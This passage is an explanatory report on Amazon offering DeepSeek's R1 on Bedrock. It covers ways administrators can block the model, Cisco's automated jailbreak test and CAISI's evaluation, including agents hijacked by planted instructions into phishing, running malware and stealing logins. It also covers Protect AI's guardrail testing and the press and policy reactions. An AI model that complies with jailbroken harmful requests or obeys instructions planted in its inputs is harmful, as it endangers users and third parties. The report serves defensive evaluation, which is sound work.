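R1's customers also lack the protection against intellectual property claims that comes with some other models on Bedrock. Anthropic, which sells its own models there, promises to defend customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. AWS makes a similar promise in its Service Terms for a list of Amazon products that includes several Nova models but no DeepSeek model. These promises wouldn't help with a dangerous answer, but they give a cautious company a reason to prefer a model they cover.

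AWS keeps one content check for itself. Under the Service Terms, Bedrock may automatically scan for harmful content and possible breaches of its rules. The scanning is aimed at misuse by customers and their users, and AWS doesn't offer it as a substitute for a guardrail. A company that receives an abuse report should acknowledge it within 24 hours, investigate and tell AWS what it has done. AWS includes a small sample of prompt identifiers in the report and advises the company to examine its logs, but Bedrock keeps these logs only once the customer turns them on, so a company that never did will have little to investigate.

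### Blocking DeepSeek across a company

AWS also told customers how to block DeepSeek's models. The AWS re:Post article is for administrators of multiple AWS accounts and relies mainly on service control policies. Administrators set these rules for one account, a group of accounts or a whole organisation, and the teams using those accounts can't override them.

For managed R1, the rule denies the calls that run the model, including requests for single, streamed and batch answers. Marketplace and JumpStart need a different rule because the model runs on machines the customer rents. AWS labels these deployments with the catalogue entry they came from, and the rule blocks any whose label contains a DeepSeek entry. An administrator can instead stop staff from subscribing to marketplace models, but this also blocks other developers' models. A company can also set up a private JumpStart catalogue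 that contains only models it has approved.

The article acknowledges that these controls do not cover Custom Model Import or EC2, probably because a team using either route supplies the model files itself, so AWS has no catalogue label to check. The article's sample log search would miss these deployments too, because it looks for "deepseek" in records of models created through SageMaker. An administrator could forbid all model imports, but banning server rentals would be impractical for most companies.

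Amazon attributes its "thousands of customers" for DeepSeek models to Custom Model Import alone, while AWS's post also counts Marketplace users. Either way, many of the companies that had deployed a DeepSeek model by March may have used a route that these rules can't block.

The rules also could only allow or forbid R1. AWS didn't let administrators require a guardrail until April 2025, so in March a company that wanted to allow R1 only with a guardrail had to trust each team to add one.

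## What safety tests of R1 found and how commentators reacted

On 31 January 2025, the day after AWS's first announcement, researchers at Cisco, an American maker of networking and security products, and the University of Pennsylvania published the best-known evidence of how R1 behaved without a guardrail. In their test, they got it to comply with all 50 of the harmful requests they tried.

### The Cisco test

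The 50 requests were a random sample from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours in seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak that would make the model comply. Software detected refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, a setting at which the same prompt should produce the same answer each time. Cisco said the whole assessment cost less than $50.

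The program found a working jailbreak for every request, so R1's attack success rate was 100%. Some reports made this result sound broader than it was. Fortune (2025) wrote that the researchers had tried "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts" on R1, but the 50 were the harmful requests, and the program supplied the jailbreaks. The test measured whether someone determined to get past R1's refusals could do so, not how often R1 would comply when an ordinary user asked directly.

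The researchers ran the same test on five other models. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, at 26%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, did almost as badly as R1, at 96%, as Tangermann reported in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*. The rates for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell between 36% and 96%, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

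Llama's 96% failure rate in a sample of 50 means that it blocked only two requests, which is too small a difference to rank it against R1. A model with a true failure rate of 94% would fail on all 50 requests in about one test out of 20. But chance can't explain the gap between R1 and o1-preview, which failed on only 13.

Llama's result shows that the weakness wasn't limited to Chinese models. Techzine argued that R1's insecurity had nothing to do with China, and noted that Llama was the exception among better-defended Western models. The result also counts against Cisco's explanation that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, "may have compromised" R1's safety. Llama 3.1 405B was neither cheap to train nor a reasoning model, while o1-preview, which did best, is a reasoning model. A reader commenting under Cisco's post suggested that DeepSeek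 had put little effort into safety. The test can't settle the question, but the reader's explanation fits the scores better.

These scores support AWS's description, in its guardrails post, of the dangers as common to open-weight models, since the two open-weight models in the test had the highest rates. But the scores don't support treating "all AI solutions" alike, as AWS did in March, because attacks succeeded against R1 almost four times as often as against o1-preview.

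Cisco had a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI Defense, a product that tests AI systems by a similar method. It used the findings to urge companies to buy third-party guardrails. AWS also recommended and sold guardrails of this kind. But a US government agency that doesn't sell guardrails got a similar result eight months later.

### The CAISI evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. They were the R1 that AWS had launched, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. The main safety findings in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* don't all concern the same model.

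| Test | Result | DeepSeek model concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak | Complied with 94%, against 8% for US models | R1-0528 |
| Hijacking of agents | 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions | R1-0528 |
| Inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many as US models | DeepSeek's models in general |

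DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, after AWS had launched the original R1. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, which implies that the original was no more secure.

In CAISI's simulations, agents that followed instructions planted by an attacker sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's announcement gives the figure of 12 as a ratio without the underlying rates, so customers can't use it to work out how often an agent built on R1 would be hijacked. American models were also vulnerable. CAISI later reported that attackers had hijacked each of 13 frontier models at least once.

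The finding about party narratives came from a set of politically sensitive questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The language of the questions may matter a good deal. In a later evaluation, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was about as heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. If R1 follows the same pattern, a company that tests it only in English could miss much of the problem. A guardrail is little help here because it can stop R1 from discussing Taiwan but can't make its answers accurate.

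CAISI had a political interest in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But politics is unlikely to explain the gap between 94% and 8%, because the gap is so wide and Cisco had found much the same weakness.

The comparison may still have favoured the American models. CAISI ran the models' weights locally rather than through the developers' APIs, so the results reflect the models alone, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. But the developers of GPT-5 and Opus 4 haven't released the weights, so CAISI presumably tested those models through the developers' own services, where filters may have blocked some of the requests. A company choosing between models may not care whether the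 protection comes from the model or from a filter around it, but with R1 on Bedrock, the company had to add the filter itself.

Neither Cisco nor CAISI tested R1 with a Bedrock guardrail. Their results describe what a customer got by ignoring AWS's recommendation.

### R1 behind a guardrail

The security company Protect AI did test R1 both with and without one. In Protect AI's *Building Robust LLM Guardrails for DeepSeek-R1 in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), the company describes a test of the managed version in four steps:

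1. It attacked R1 without a guardrail, using Recon, its automated testing tool. It counted 560 successful attacks and rated 105 of them critical.
2. It had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 analyse the critical attacks, and used the analysis to build a guardrail. This combined content filters at their highest setting with denied topics, banned phrases and other rules.
3. It ran the 105 critical prompts through the guardrail, which blocked 90 of them (86%) and let 15 through.
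4. It attacked R1 again with the guardrail in place. Recon's overall risk score fell from Medium to Low.

Protect AI doesn't say how many attacks it attempted in the first step, so its count can't be converted to a success rate and compared with Cisco's. Its summary also says that the guardrail blocked 100% of the critical threats, which contradicts the 86% reported earlier. The higher figure may refer to the second round of attacks, since a prompt that gets past a guardrail can still fail on R1, but Protect AI published no counts for that round.

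The 86% figure probably overstates how well the guardrail would do against new attacks, because Protect AI tested it on the same attacks used to build it. Even so, about one in seven got through. The guardrail also blocked some legitimate requests, though the company doesn't report how many. However, the third step checked only prompts, so if any of the 15 attacks that got through had produced a harmful answer, the output filters might still have caught it.

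Two employees of Protect AI, an AWS partner now owned by Palo Alto Networks, and two from AWS wrote a companion post for AWS's partner blog. In *Protect DeepSeek model deployments with Protect AI and Amazon Bedrock*, Raina, Zhang and colleagues advise customers to scan R1 with Protect AI's product Recon, set up a guardrail and scan again before going live. They are franker than AWS was in its launch posts, writing that researchers had identified "critical vulnerabilities" in R1 that raised concerns about its reliability for business use, though their post also promotes a product that finds such vulnerabilities.

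Scanning before and after is sound advice regardless of who sells the scanner, because it tests the model and the filter together. No independent group appears to have published such a test of R1 on Bedrock. Kang and colleagues tested Bedrock's filter without R1.

### Why the model's own refusals still matter

A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of protection combine. Suppose that a company's input and output filters together miss 5% of harmful exchanges. The share of harmful requests that end with a harmful answer reaching the user is then:

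harmful answers delivered = share the model complies with × share the filters miss

If the filters miss 5% of harmful answers, a model that always complies would deliver harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests (1 × 0.05), or 50 out of 1,000. A model that complies 26% of the time would deliver them to 1.3% (0.26 × 0.05), or 13 out of 1,000. To get the first model down to 13, the company would need filters that missed only 1.3%.

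The calculation assumes that the filters miss the same share of exchanges whether or not the model would have complied. That may not hold, because a prompt disguised well enough to get past a model's refusals may also get past a filter. In the worst case, the second model would comply with every request the filters missed, and its rate would also be 5%. The first model's rate is 5% either way, because it never refuses.

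Under the same assumption, replacing the 5% miss rate with Protect AI's figure of about 14% raises the two rates to 14% and 3.7%. The compliance rates also overstate the risk in everyday use, because they come from a program that was searching for jailbreaks.

However, the filter stops far more harmful answers from the weaker model. In the original example, it stops 950 from the model that always complies and 247 from the other. Cisco's result therefore strengthened AWS's case for guardrails but also gave customers a reason to consider a different model.

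A guardrail on Bedrock can protect a bank's assistant from the bank's users, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading R1 and running it elsewhere without the filter. CAISI made this point in 2026 about GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak than its Chinese predecessors, but people who host it themselves can still get around its safeguards.

### How the trade press read the advice

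Most of the trade press covered AWS's launch as a story about cloud services and Chinese data collection. In *DeepSeek R1 is now on AWS as hyperscalers move fast*, the British technology site The Stack called worry about sending data to China "moot" if the model runs in American cloud regions. American hosting keeps DeepSeek from collecting prompts, but it doesn't fix the weaknesses that Cisco found. HiddenLayer, another seller of AI security products, warned on the day of AWS's launch that R1 raised security risks whether DeepSeek hosted it or a company ran it on its own machines.

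The Stack also told readers that users "must" integrate R1 with Bedrock Guardrails. AWS only recommended it, as AWSInsider correctly reported.

The Stack's mistaken "must" probably came from AWS's January news post, which said that R1 on Marketplace "can only be used with Bedrock's ApplyGuardrail API". The Stack quoted that sentence directly after its claim. AWS meant that ApplyGuardrail was the only way to use a guardrail with that version of R1, but read alone, the sentence sounds as if R1 won't run without one. A manager who believed The Stack's claim might have assumed that AWS was enforcing the filter and never checked whether anyone had set one up.

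The chief technology officer of a large multinational financial company told The Stack that a team was already exploring R1 on Bedrock.

David Ramel, who wrote the AWSInsider article, also covered the March launch for Virtualization Review. He linked AWS's "strongly recommend" wording to the concerns that had led some organisations to ban DeepSeek. Those concerns may well have been part of AWS's motive, though AWS didn't give them as a reason. The explanation is an awkward fit because many of the bans were about where data went, which American hosting dealt with. Guardrails deal mainly with what R1 writes, which would have been a problem even without the bans.

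Valle, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, called the March launch a "logical move" for a company that had sold access to other developers' models since 2023, but said security and compliance "could potentially be more problematic" because the technology was DeepSeek's. The commentary mentions both Amazon's assurances about encryption and access controls and its advice to use guardrails, but doesn't specify what might go wrong.

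Ramel's March article and Valle's commentary both report that AWS recommended a filter, but neither mentions the Cisco test, which had shown more than five weeks earlier how badly R1 did without one.

### What security and policy writers made of AWS's role

Few specialists in security, policy or AI safety appear to have written about AWS's role in any detail. Security researchers mostly tested the model, and policy writers mostly argued about bans and export controls. GZERO Media, for example, mentioned AWS only in passing, to contrast government bans with R1's arrival on the big American cloud platforms.

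One exception is Haiman Wong of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. In a commentary of 4 February 2025, she praised Microsoft, AWS and the chip company Cerebras for finding secure ways to offer R1 within days. R Street's *Tech companies’ approach to DeepSeek offers promising alternative to restrictions* summarises her argument that bans in the United States would have little effect on global use, because the weights were already public, and could hold back American innovation. She argued that it would be better to run the model in a controlled and monitored setting.

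Wong is persuasive about bans but uses the word "secure" too loosely. Her commentary for the R Street Institute lists both leaked chat histories and successful jailbreaks among DeepSeek's failures. Moving R1 to an American cloud fixes the leaks but leaves the model just as easy to jailbreak. Her argument also fits AWS less well because her main example is Microsoft, which turned its filter on by default.

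Gogia, the analyst quoted by Computerworld, was more critical of cloud marketplaces in general. He warned that they offer models of "ambiguous provenance" and that this creates significant risk for American companies. He advised companies to audit where their models come from instead of trusting the vendor. R1's developer and licence were public, but its training data was not, and AWS hosting it on Bedrock didn't change that.

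A reader of Cisco's post asked why AWS had announced R1 on Bedrock and SageMaker without stating the level of exposure that Cisco had reported. AWS announced R1 a day before Cisco published, which partly explains the omission, but the March launch posts don't mention Cisco's results either.

### Hosting and adoption by late 2026

By November 2026 the argument had moved from R1 to Chinese open-weight models as a group. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) takes the opposite view to Wong's, arguing that American hosting helps Chinese models spread, which increases China's influence and earns money for its AI companies. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon Bedrock, were offering DeepSeek's latest model.

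On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on the same trend. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is "hard to track" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the models' attractions are low price, easy customisation and good performance.

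The committees accepted part of what AWS had told its customers about hosting in 2025. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), they said that user data is much less likely to go directly to China if the models run in the United States. Airbnb told them that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months.

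Both companies said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. This complicates the claim by Bresnick and his co-authors that wider use brings Chinese companies revenue, at least when customers run their own copies. Use is also hard to track, partly because spending figures are a poor measure of it when a model is free to download.
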